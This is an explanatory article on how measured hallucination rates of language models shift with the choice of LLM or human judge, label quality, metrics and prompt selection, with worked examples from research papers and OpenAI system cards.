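Granite-4.2 has the opposite problem. It didn't flag 79 answers that at least two other judges flagged. It is probably a poor judge, but agreement among the others doesn't prove it. Language models can share misconceptions, and four judges might all wrongly reject unusual but correct advice.

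Only dental hygiene experts can settle which judge is right, and none has graded the answers. A language model also generated the scenarios and the coaches' training data, and no expert checked them. DeShong and colleagues therefore don't claim that either judge is right, and treat the unconfirmed flags as a list for experts to examine.

### A judge can be strict on one question and lenient on another

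GPT-6.1 Sol's strictness depended on what it was judging. It gave the lowest marks of the five judges for correctness, completeness and safety. But for following instructions, it gave the Granite coach a perfect average of 1.000, while Qwen3.8 gave the same answers 0.831.

The faithfulness results are more puzzling. GPT-6.1 Sol gave both coaches higher marks for faithfulness than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, even though it flagged more hallucinations in both and the faithfulness question also penalises unsupported assumptions and invented patient details. One possible reason is that judges marked faithfulness on a five-point scale, so they could take off a little for a small invention. The hallucination question allowed only yes or no, so they had to decide whether a small invention counted at all. DeShong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

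The judges also reacted differently to obvious nonsense. In 35 answers from two of its training versions, the Qwen coach kept writing until it reached the length limit, and nearly all of these answers had repeated, unrelated or fabricated text after the feedback. The researchers compared them with 365 normal answers from the same two versions.

| Judge | Runaway answers flagged | Normal answers flagged |
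|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2 30B | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.4% | 18.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was much stricter than Claude on normal answers, but Claude flagged one more of the 35 runaway answers. Qwen3.8's average mark for relevance fell from 0.990 to 0.607 on the runaway answers, so it seems to have treated much of the extra text as off-topic instead of false, which is reasonable for some of it. A model that sometimes rambles would therefore get a higher hallucination rate from some judges and almost the same rate from others.

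### A second judge for HalluLens

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested whether changing the judge would overturn their conclusions. They compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, for example from the probabilities it assigns to its words or from how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A useful estimator gives higher uncertainty to hallucinated answers.

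Some of their data came from HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang's group. Three older models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B) answered short questions based on Wikipedia, wrote longer answers about Wikipedia topics, and responded to questions about things that don't exist. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was the original judge, and the researchers then had a Qwen model label hallucinations as well. Because the uncertainty scores don't depend on the judge, the researchers could see whether the new labels changed which estimators looked best.

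The two judges' labels agreed strongly on the short questions and the nonexistent things. They differed more on the long answers, where the Qwen judge found fewer hallucinations. But it ranked the answers in much the same order, so the comparison of the estimators remained valid.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first judge finds that 40%, 55% and 70% of the claims in three answers are supported, and a more lenient judge finds 50%, 65% and 80%. The average error rate drops from 45% to 35%, but the first answer is still the worst and the third is still the best. An estimator that was most uncertain about the first answer and least uncertain about the third gets full credit from both judges. (A cut-off for an acceptable answer could still cause trouble. At 60%, the first judge fails two answers and the second fails one.)

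This is encouraging, but it concerns the ranking of estimators, not language models. All the estimators are tested on the same answers, so when a judge wrongly rejects an answer, the mistake affects all of them. Two language models write different answers, so uneven mistakes by the judge can still reverse their ranking.

The results also depended much more on the task than on the judge. When Agnimo and colleagues compared the order of the estimators on different datasets, the average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The finding that certain estimators work better on a particular task is therefore stable, but there is little reason to expect the same estimators to do best on other tasks.

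The ranking of language models can depend on the metric, even with a single judge. In the long answers, the original judge found support for 41.8% of claims by Llama 2 13B and 36.7% of claims by Llama 2 7B, so the larger model had the lower claim-level error rate. But the smaller model wrote 35 claims per answer, compared with 19 for the larger one, and F1@K gives a higher score to answers with more supported claims. With K set to 32, the smaller model scored 0.38 and the larger one 0.31.

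### Orderings, gaps and levels

Error rates rarely stay the same when the judge or its instructions change, but the ranking of the systems often does, particularly when one system is clearly better than the rest. In the scribe experiment, Scribe A had the smallest share of candidates confirmed under both the panel and the single reviewer with the low burden of proof. Scribes B and C, which had been close in the full audit (errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of notes), swapped places.

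The gap between the products was much less stable. The highest confirmation rate was 4.5 times the lowest under the panel, but only 1.2 times the lowest under the single reviewer. Fox and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the products, partly because Scribe A received written transcripts while the other two received audio. The comparison does show that a product's apparent lead can nearly disappear when the judge counts more kinds of error.

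The measured difference in hallucination rates between the dental coaches also depended on the judge. All five judges flagged the Qwen coach more often than the Granite coach, by 17.5 percentage points with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 1 to 3.5 points with the others. Only the GPT-6.1 Sol gap was too large to put down to chance. Replacing the Qwen coach with the Granite coach would lower the measured rate of hallucinated answers by 45% with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and by 15% with Qwen3.8.

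On correctness, three judges gave the Granite coach a higher average and two gave the Qwen coach a higher one, but no gap was larger than 0.036 and none was clearly different from zero. The Qwen coach's average varied much more between judges, from 0.701 to 0.956. Comparing one coach's score from GPT-6.1 Sol with the other's from Gemma would therefore mostly measure the difference between the judges.

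Judges can agree on the order without establishing how large an improvement is. Of the 39 flags that only GPT-6.1 Sol raised, 29 were on the Qwen coach's answers and 10 on the Granite coach's. Without those flags, the gap it measured between the coaches falls from 17.5 points to 8. More than half of the largest difference in the experiment therefore depends on 39 answers that no expert has checked.

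## Studies that check judges against people

When people have labelled the same claims as a judge, researchers can count the judge's misses and false alarms. These counts are reliable only if the people's labels are correct, and they sometimes aren't.

### Equal accuracy, different error rates

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on eleven datasets that people had already labelled. They counted one dataset, which mixes four kinds of text, as four, for a total of fourteen. Most of the text is summaries and answers written by language models, split into sentences. The judge decides whether a supplied document fully supports each sentence, so the test measures faithfulness. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small MiniCheck models, which other researchers had trained for this task.

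Developers of such judges usually compare them by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on supported and unsupported sentences. The two best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B, scored nearly the same (76.9% and 76.7%) but often flagged different sentences. On five of the fourteen datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the sentences that at least one of them flagged.

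Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how strict a judge is. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck both scored about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck caught 67% and wrongly flagged 47%. If a fifth of the sentences in a text were unsupported and these rates held, the measured error rate would be 36% with GPT-4 Turbo and 51% with Bespoke-MiniCheck.

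The next table shows the error rates of one summarising model, first on broadcast interviews and then on meetings.

| Who judged | Interviews, share of sentences | Interviews, share of summaries | Meetings, share of sentences | Meetings, share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2% | 49.0% | 14.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% | 15.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.7% | 37.5% | 35.4% | 60.6% |
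| Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B | 15.7% | 40.4% | 17.2% | 38.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 24.8% | 64.4% | 23.9% | 49.0% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% | 35.8% | 61.5% |

On the interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had almost the same balanced accuracy (68.5% and 68.8%), but one reported five times as many unsupported sentences as the other. GPT-4 Turbo missed most of the errors in the interview summaries, but on the meetings its rate of unsupported sentences was within about a point of the human rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too lenient on the interviews and far too strict on the meetings. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's strictness on one kind of text and assume it will be the same on another.

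The judges did better at comparing models. No judge found one model significantly better than another when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. But the judges sometimes found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. GPT-4 Turbo made these smaller mistakes on 26% of pairs of models and Bespoke-MiniCheck on 20%. This test isn't very demanding, because the human labels showed no significant difference between most of the models.

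### Copied errors and honest paraphrases

Godbole and Jia also found that the judges' mistakes varied with how much of a sentence's wording came from the document, measured as the share of its two-word sequences that also appear there. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported sentences that copied heavily. A judge could easily miss the error in a summary that repeats a sentence from the lighthouse brochure but changes the date. The judges also wrongly rejected supported sentences more often when the wording was new.

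The second pattern affects judges that can't read a long document all at once. They read it in pieces and accept a sentence if any piece supports it. If a sentence combines a fact from the first page with one from the last, there may be no single piece that supports all of it.

Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on whole documents and then on the same documents split into pieces of 500 tokens (a few hundred words). They looked at sentences whose matching words in the document ended up in different pieces. On eight of eleven datasets, more than 10% of the verdicts on these sentences changed from supported to unsupported. Fewer than 5% changed the other way.

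Both patterns put a model that rewrites and combines information at a disadvantage to one that copies. The judge's false-alarm rate then differs between the two models, so the judge may rank the less accurate one first.

### Agreeing with people by accident

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods. Some count the words that an answer shares with a reference, some use trained classifiers, and one uses GPT-4 to judge whether the answer contains a hallucination. The researchers applied these methods to answers from 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Those answers had no human labels, so the researchers measured the methods' agreement with people on older datasets of dialogues and short answers.

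GPT-4 agreed with people best on average. Its F1 score, adjusted for unequal numbers of good and bad answers, averaged 0.74 across five datasets and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three datasets of similar dialogues. On the other two datasets it scored 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

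Two of the other methods labelled every answer in two datasets as a hallucination. Most of those answers were hallucinations, so these methods agreed with the better judges most of the time. A high agreement rate can therefore mean very little unless the researchers also report how many answers were hallucinations.

The choice of method also affected the conclusions about the 37 models. When GPT-4 was the judge, larger models did better on both sets of questions, but several other methods showed no clear improvement with size. The Gemma models often declined to answer. This gave them good scores from GPT-4 and Critic, because a refusal makes no false claims, but poor scores from a method that rewards similarity to the source text.

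### Mistakes in the human labels

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the eleven datasets that Godbole and Jia used. Each example has a statement, a document and a human label. Rereading all of them would have taken too long, so the researchers used language models to find suspicious labels.

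1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In about 40% of the examples, at least one model contradicted the human label.
2. Three more automatic judges checked the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. An example stayed in only if all three approved, which left 344.
3. Five of the researchers went through these 344, with two people reading each one. An example took about four minutes on average.

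They concluded that the human label was wrong in 117 cases (6.7% of the examples), that 159 cases (9.1%) were ambiguous, and that the language model was wrong in the other 68. The first two figures are minimums, because the search couldn't find a mistake that all four models shared with the original annotators. The percentages also don't describe the original benchmarks, since an earlier filter had discarded about 42% of the statements as too vague to check.

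The two readers gave matching answers on only 52.4% of the examples at first, and the researchers had to review 171 examples again. Some examples were ambiguous because of precision, such as when the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000. In other cases the verdict depended on what the reader already knew. One football report uses "Red Devils" and "United" for the same club, and a reader who doesn't know the nickname can't confirm the statement.

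Seo's group corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to make ClearFacts, the collection that Liu's group later used to test TriQua. The cleaning changed the judges' ranking. These are the top five before cleaning, with their macro-F1 scores.

| Judge | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
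| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

Scores rose by 8 to 13 points without any change to the judges. So when a judge disagrees with people, some of the disagreement may come from the labels.

MiniCheck's drop in the ranking is harder to interpret, because every corrected label moved towards the verdict of at least one of the four general-purpose models that had searched for mistakes. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and Claude may classify statements in much the same way, which would give them an advantage over a specialised judge like MiniCheck.

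### Errors that readers don't mind

Correcting labels doesn't help when people disagree about what should count as an error. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) has separate labels for such cases. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 texts.

An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the source text, or adds something that neither the text nor general knowledge supports. A *benign* one isn't in the text but is true or reasonable, so a reader would accept it. A *questionable* one is a borderline case that people might classify differently. Each summary received the most serious label that an annotator gave any part of it. Unwanted was the most serious, followed by questionable and then benign.

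The share of summaries with a hallucination depends on which labels are included. Ranks among the ten models are in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With questionable and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (joint 3rd) | 54.7% (3rd) | 68.0% (3rd) |
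| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (joint 3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9th) | 77.3% (8th) | 84.0% (8th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had the same share of summaries with unwanted hallucinations, but in 21.3% of Claude's summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition. A judge that counts every addition would therefore put Claude close to Mistral 7B, while one that counts only unwanted hallucinations would put it level with Llama. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also swap places, but this means much less because it depends on three or four summaries out of 75.

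These rates are high partly because Bao's group chose texts whose summaries existing judges had disagreed about. They aren't estimates of how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

The annotators agreed fairly well on the clear cases. Their agreement was 0.749 when only consistent and unwanted summaries were compared, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.582 when "questionable" was added as a third category. Even without that third category, the best automatic judge reached a balanced accuracy of only 62.3%, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the hallucinations the judges missed were unwanted.

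### Cardiology answers, checked flag by flag

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined every flag that one judge raised. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. It flagged a claim only if a passage contradicted it, so claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted didn't count as errors. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran the procedure three times, which produced 606 flags.

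| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 | 46.9% |
| A mistake by the judge | 235 | 38.8% |
| A claim that another source supports | 50 | 8.3% |
| A claim that follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the judge's flags were true hallucinations, depending on how it retrieved its passages. Counting flagged claims that were outdated as errors, as a doctor might well do with advice from a replaced guideline, would raise the overall share from 47% to 53%.

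The researchers sorted the flags, and a practising internist then reviewed the ones they considered true hallucinations. Because the 606 flags included many repeats, the internist had 62 distinct claims to review and confirmed 59 of them. The internist saw only suspected hallucinations, so the review could lower their number but not raise it.

The true share of correct flags may be higher, because GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had counted as the first judge's mistakes. If all 113 were real errors, about 66% of the flags would be correct. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, and both judges saw the same passages, so they may have misread the guidelines in the same way. Masimov and colleagues list these cases for re-examination.

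The judge's misses are harder to count. In a single run with one retrieval method, it flagged 36–41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations. Combining three runs raised the share to 71–80%. But GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run, so an unflagged hallucination may not have been in that run's answer. The 59 also exclude any hallucinations the judge never flagged.

To estimate how many errors the judge had missed, the researchers sampled 300 claims it had accepted. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of them. The internist then reviewed all 11, plus 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either judge's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were two of the 89.

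The 100 reviewed claims contained five errors, but 5% would be too high an estimate because the disputed claims were over-represented. Each group has to count in proportion to its share of the 300:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, so the estimate is rough. All five errors were small but may still be important. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

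This estimate changes what the false alarms imply about the error rate. The judge accepted 14,274 claims in the full experiment, and 3.2% of them is about 450 missed errors, compared with 322 flags that weren't true hallucinations. By this arithmetic, the judge flagged 4.1% of the claims it accepted or rejected, while about 4.9% were actually wrong. More than half of its flags were wrong, and it may still have reported too few errors overall. (With the confidence interval, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 8.4%, so it may also have reported too many.)

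GPT-5.4 rewrote the flagged claims, including those flagged by mistake, and introduced errors into 15 distinct claims that had been correct.

### Correct answers with errors added

Researchers can also test a judge by creating the errors themselves. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 100 correct answers and then add errors to each in four steps. In one answer about American independence, the first step changes the date of the declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The second changes the year to 1781, and by the last step the colonies win independence from Spain rather than Britain.

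A good judge should give each more damaged version of an answer a lower score than the one before. Methods that split an answer into claims and compared them with the correct answer ranked the versions almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.96 (ignoring the minus sign). Language models that scored the whole answer at once had correlations between 0.70 and 0.86. RAGAS, one of the splitting methods, also gave scores close to the share of original facts that remained. Its score fell from 1 to about 0.2 for the most damaged answers, which kept about 20% of their original facts.

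The test measures whether a judge notices planted errors. It provides little evidence of how often a judge marks true but obscure details as false, because the reference answer contains everything the judge needs.

### Are judges too strict, or do people miss errors?

When a judge flags a claim that a person accepted, the judge may be too strict, or the person may have missed an error by checking too quickly.

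The cardiology audit is good recent evidence that judges can be too strict, since 235 of the 606 flags were on claims that matched the guideline. Some of this was probably due to using a small, cheap judge. Keeping only the flags that GPT-5.4 also raised would leave 383, of which 234 (61%) were true hallucinations. A stronger second judge would remove many of the false alarms, but it would also miss 50 real errors that the first judge caught.

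The best-known case for the other explanation is SAFE. In 2024, Wei's group compared its verdicts with the labels that FActScore's annotators had given to about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then rechecked 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full access to the internet. They decided that SAFE was right in 76 cases and the annotators in 19. If those 100 were typical, the annotators had mislabelled at least 23% of all the facts. (OpenAI has made a similar argument about the grader behind its own published rates.)

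But the annotators worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. The 76 cases may therefore include true facts that the annotators rightly rejected under their instructions, as well as errors they overlooked. The researchers were also evaluating their own system.

FaithBench has more direct evidence that people overlook errors. Its annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Agreement rose sharply after they discussed their differences, and Bao and colleagues concluded that even experienced annotators can miss hallucinations. Some annotators may have given in to a persuasive colleague, although the instructions encouraged them to keep verdicts they were confident in.

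Seo's group also found more wrong labels than wrong verdicts among the clear cases they inspected, but most of those labels were wrong in the opposite direction, because the people had been too strict. After cleaning, the collection had slightly more statements labelled "supported" than before, even though the researchers had also removed ambiguous ones. This is only possible if more than half of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". In those cases, at least one of the language models had been right to accept the statement.

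An agreement percentage can't distinguish between these situations. Someone has to review the disagreements in both directions, with the same evidence the judge had and without knowing who gave which verdict. The cardiology study did part of this, but its blind review covered only the claims the judge had accepted and relied on a single doctor.

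## Error rates published by developers and leaderboards

The judge behind OpenAI's best-known error rates is a language model with web access, described in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5. It extracts the claims in an answer and checks for major and minor factual errors. People who independently checked the extracted claims agreed with the judge 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did.

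The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. OpenAI charted the results for GPT-5 Thinking and its predecessor, o3, and for the faster GPT-5 Main and its predecessor, GPT-4o. The last column below is estimated from the other figures with the earlier formula for converting a claim-level rate into a response-level one.

| Model | Claims wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
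|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

GPT-5 Thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, which was 95.5% of its claims, so it made about 7.5 claims in total per response. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, 29% of responses would contain an error, but the published response-level error rate is 4.8%.

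### What "major" and clustering each explain

The claim-level rate counts both minor and major errors, but the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error. Errors may also cluster in fewer responses, which would leave more responses with none. Either effect could lower 29% towards 4.8%, and the published figures put some limits on the size of each effect.

If every error was major, all of GPT-5 Thinking's wrong claims would have to be clustered in 4.8% of its responses. The model made about 0.34 wrong claims per response on average, so each faulty response would need about seven, when a typical response has only seven or eight claims in total. It is hard to believe that the model's responses were all either flawless or almost entirely wrong. For o3, the same calculation gives about five wrong claims out of nine, which is less implausible but still high.

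If errors don't cluster at all, major errors would make up about 0.65% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims, or one in seven of its wrong claims. For o3, they would make up 2.8% of claims, or slightly more than one in five of its wrong claims. If errors cluster somewhat, as they did in several of the studies above, a larger share of them must be major. Most of GPT-5 Thinking's wrong claims were probably minor in either case, so the 4.8% depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between minor and major errors. OpenAI's section on hallucinations doesn't define that line.

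The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. Compared with o3, GPT-5 Thinking had a 65% lower share of wrong claims, 78% fewer responses with a major error and, by the independence estimate, 58% fewer responses with any error. GPT-5 Main's reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26%, 44% and 27% on the same three measures.

Part of the response-level improvement comes from the new models making fewer claims. GPT-5 Thinking made about 15% fewer claims per response than o3, and GPT-5 Main made about 16% fewer than GPT-4o. Both new models also made fewer correct claims per response than the models they replaced.

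### What 75% agreement leaves open

The 75% agreement between the judge and people probably wasn't measured on a random sample of claims like those in the chart. It seems low for a judge that measures an error rate of 4.5%, since a judge that accepted every claim might agree with people more often. In the chart, the judge flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims. If it disagreed with people on 25% of such claims, then at least 12% of the claims were ones that people rejected and the judge accepted, so people would have flagged about as many claims as the judge, or more. That fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that the judge caught more errors.

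More likely, the sample contained an unusually high share of flagged or difficult claims. In that case, the 75% figure is weak evidence of how the judge performs on ordinary text. Correcting the published rates would require the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from an agreement percentage alone.

Correcting for the judge's errors could change the results substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge caught 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flagged 2% of correct ones. The true error rates would then be about 3.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 13.7% for o3, so GPT-5 Thinking's rate would be 77% lower than o3's instead of 65% lower. Wrongly flagged claims would have made OpenAI's improvement look smaller than it was, provided that the judge flagged correct claims equally often for both models.

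### One model with several error rates

OpenAI also measured GPT-5 Thinking on questions from LongFact and requests for biographies from FActScore, using a different judge.

1. The o3 model lists all the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt.
2. The claims go into batches of ten.
3. Another instance of o3 receives each batch together with the prompt and the full response. It browses the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

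Giving the judge the whole response should reduce the loss of context that made such a difference in the DnDScore experiments. The relevance filter might discard many relevant claims, as Song and colleagues found SAFE's filter did.

OpenAI charted claim-level error rates for five models on three sets of prompts, and with browsing on, they ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. The rate for o3 was therefore at most 5.7%, compared with 12.7% on ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, so its rate was about 1% or lower, compared with 4.5% on the conversations. The two tests used different prompts and different judges, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed to the difference.

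All these rates are far below the 42% that Min and colleagues reported for ChatGPT's biographies in 2023. The models have improved since then, but some of the fall to a few percent comes from changes in the test, because o3 can check claims against the whole web instead of only Wikipedia, and the newer models could look things up as they wrote.

Aigazine, an AI news site, reports another, later pair of error rates for GPT-5 Thinking on ChatGPT-style prompts and attributes them to the GPT-5.2 system card.

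| Model | Claims wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, original card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If Aigazine's figures are right, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell by three quarters between the two cards, while its response-level rate rose by half. A change in the judge's strictness alone would normally move both rates in the same direction.

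One possible cause is that responses contained more claims. If 1.1% of claims are wrong and 7.3% of responses contain a major error, responses must average at least 6.6 claims. That minimum assumes that every error is major and no response contains more than one. If only a third of the wrong claims are major, the minimum rises to about 20. The original test found an average of 7.5 claims per response. A judge that splits responses into smaller claims would raise the average, and so would prompts that call for longer answers. OpenAI also takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of older models, so "GPT-5 Thinking" may not have been exactly the same model in both tests.

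Comparing GPT-5.2's rates with GPT-5 Thinking's in the original card would suggest that GPT-5.2's claims were 82% less likely to be wrong, but that its responses were 21% more likely to contain a major error. In the newer figures for both models, GPT-5.2's claims were 27% less likely to be wrong and its responses were 21% less likely to contain a major error.

OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with new ones unless the new table repeats them, because policies, judges and datasets change over time. The warning is in the section on disallowed content, but the reasoning applies equally to factual errors.

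### Better claims, almost the same responses

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported that the model's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

The first figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for example from 70% to 86%. The error rate would then have more than halved, so responses would need roughly twice as many claims to contain errors almost as often. OpenAI may instead have meant that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, which would require a much smaller increase in the number of claims.

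To illustrate that second reading, suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response and 10% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, 65% of its responses would contain at least one. GPT-5.5 would get 7.7% of its claims wrong, and a 3% relative fall in the share of responses with errors would bring that share to 63%. Both figures would hold if GPT-5.5 made about 12.5 claims per response, a quarter more than GPT-5.4.

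| Illustration | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 10 | 12.5 |
| Claims wrong | 10% | 7.7% |
| Wrong claims per response | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Correct claims per response | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Responses with an error | 65% | 63% |

A reader would encounter nearly as many errors per response as before, along with more correct information. Whether that is a real improvement depends on whether the reader wanted the extra information. The judge could also produce the same two percentages by splitting text more finely, but only if it did so more for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, perhaps because GPT-5.5's writing was denser.

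### Prompts on which earlier models failed

The GPT-5.5 figures come from harder prompts than the original GPT-5 figures did. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details, and tested GPT-5.5 on them. OpenAI describes these prompts as especially prone to hallucination, so the rates don't directly measure how often the model makes errors in ordinary use.

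OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again used flagged conversations and reported how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

Checking whether a response repeats a specific error that a user reported avoids several problems with strictness. The judge doesn't have to split the response into claims. It also doesn't have to decide which errors are serious, because the user already found this one annoying enough to report. Length makes little difference, since a longer response can add new errors without repeating the reported one.

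But a model can also pass by leaving out the subject of the complaint, or by replacing the old error with a different one. The user who complained may have been wrong. And the test doesn't include errors that users never notice, such as an invented detail about a lighthouse keeper.

The choice of test conversations can favour a new model even if it is no more accurate than an old one. Suppose two models are each wrong about 5% of topics, but mostly different topics. If users flag the old model's errors and OpenAI tests both models on those conversations, the new model will do much better, because the test contains only topics that the old one got wrong. Testing on conversations flagged for the new model's errors would favour the old model instead. The effect on the published comparisons depends on which models' responses users had flagged, and OpenAI describes those models only as prior models.

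OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the same two measures. Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at very low reasoning settings. An appendix reports similar results for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna compared with their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

The hallucination sections of the Astra card don't explain whether a trivially false claim counts as an error, or whether a technically true one does. This matters for the response-level rate, because a single rounded height, if counted as an error, makes the whole response count as faulty. If the judge often flags such slips, most long responses from either model will fail, and a real reduction in serious errors will be hard to see.

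The measures have shifted several times in just over a year.

| OpenAI publication | Prompts | Errors that count at response level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT prompts | At least one major error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations flagged by users | Any factual error |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Conversations flagged by users | Any error; the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 updates, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes prompts | Any factual error |
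| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations flagged by users | Any error; the flagged error |

The August updates show how much a model's measured improvement can depend on the choice of prompts. OpenAI tested new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on three sets of prompts, using a language model with web access as the judge for each. Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the fact-heavy and flagged prompts. Reporting only the medical, legal and financial results would make the two models look equally improved.

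### When OpenAI questioned its own judges

OpenAI's cards contain a few admissions about judges that bear directly on how far to trust a rate.

The clearest example is in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports scores on a test of expert tasks, in fields such as science, law and engineering, that OpenAI had translated into several languages. OpenAI made the judge stricter after testing its older deep research model and before testing ChatGPT agent. It estimated that the older model would score around 3% lower in each language under the new judge, but left the old scores unadjusted in the table.

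The 3% comes from a test of task accuracy, so it can't be applied to a hallucination rate. Still, the table compared a new model under a strict judge with an old model under a more lenient one, so any advantage for ChatGPT agent was larger than it appeared, and a small disadvantage might not have been real. OpenAI could estimate the effect because it knew that the judge had changed, but an outside reader who saw only the two columns of scores could not have detected it.

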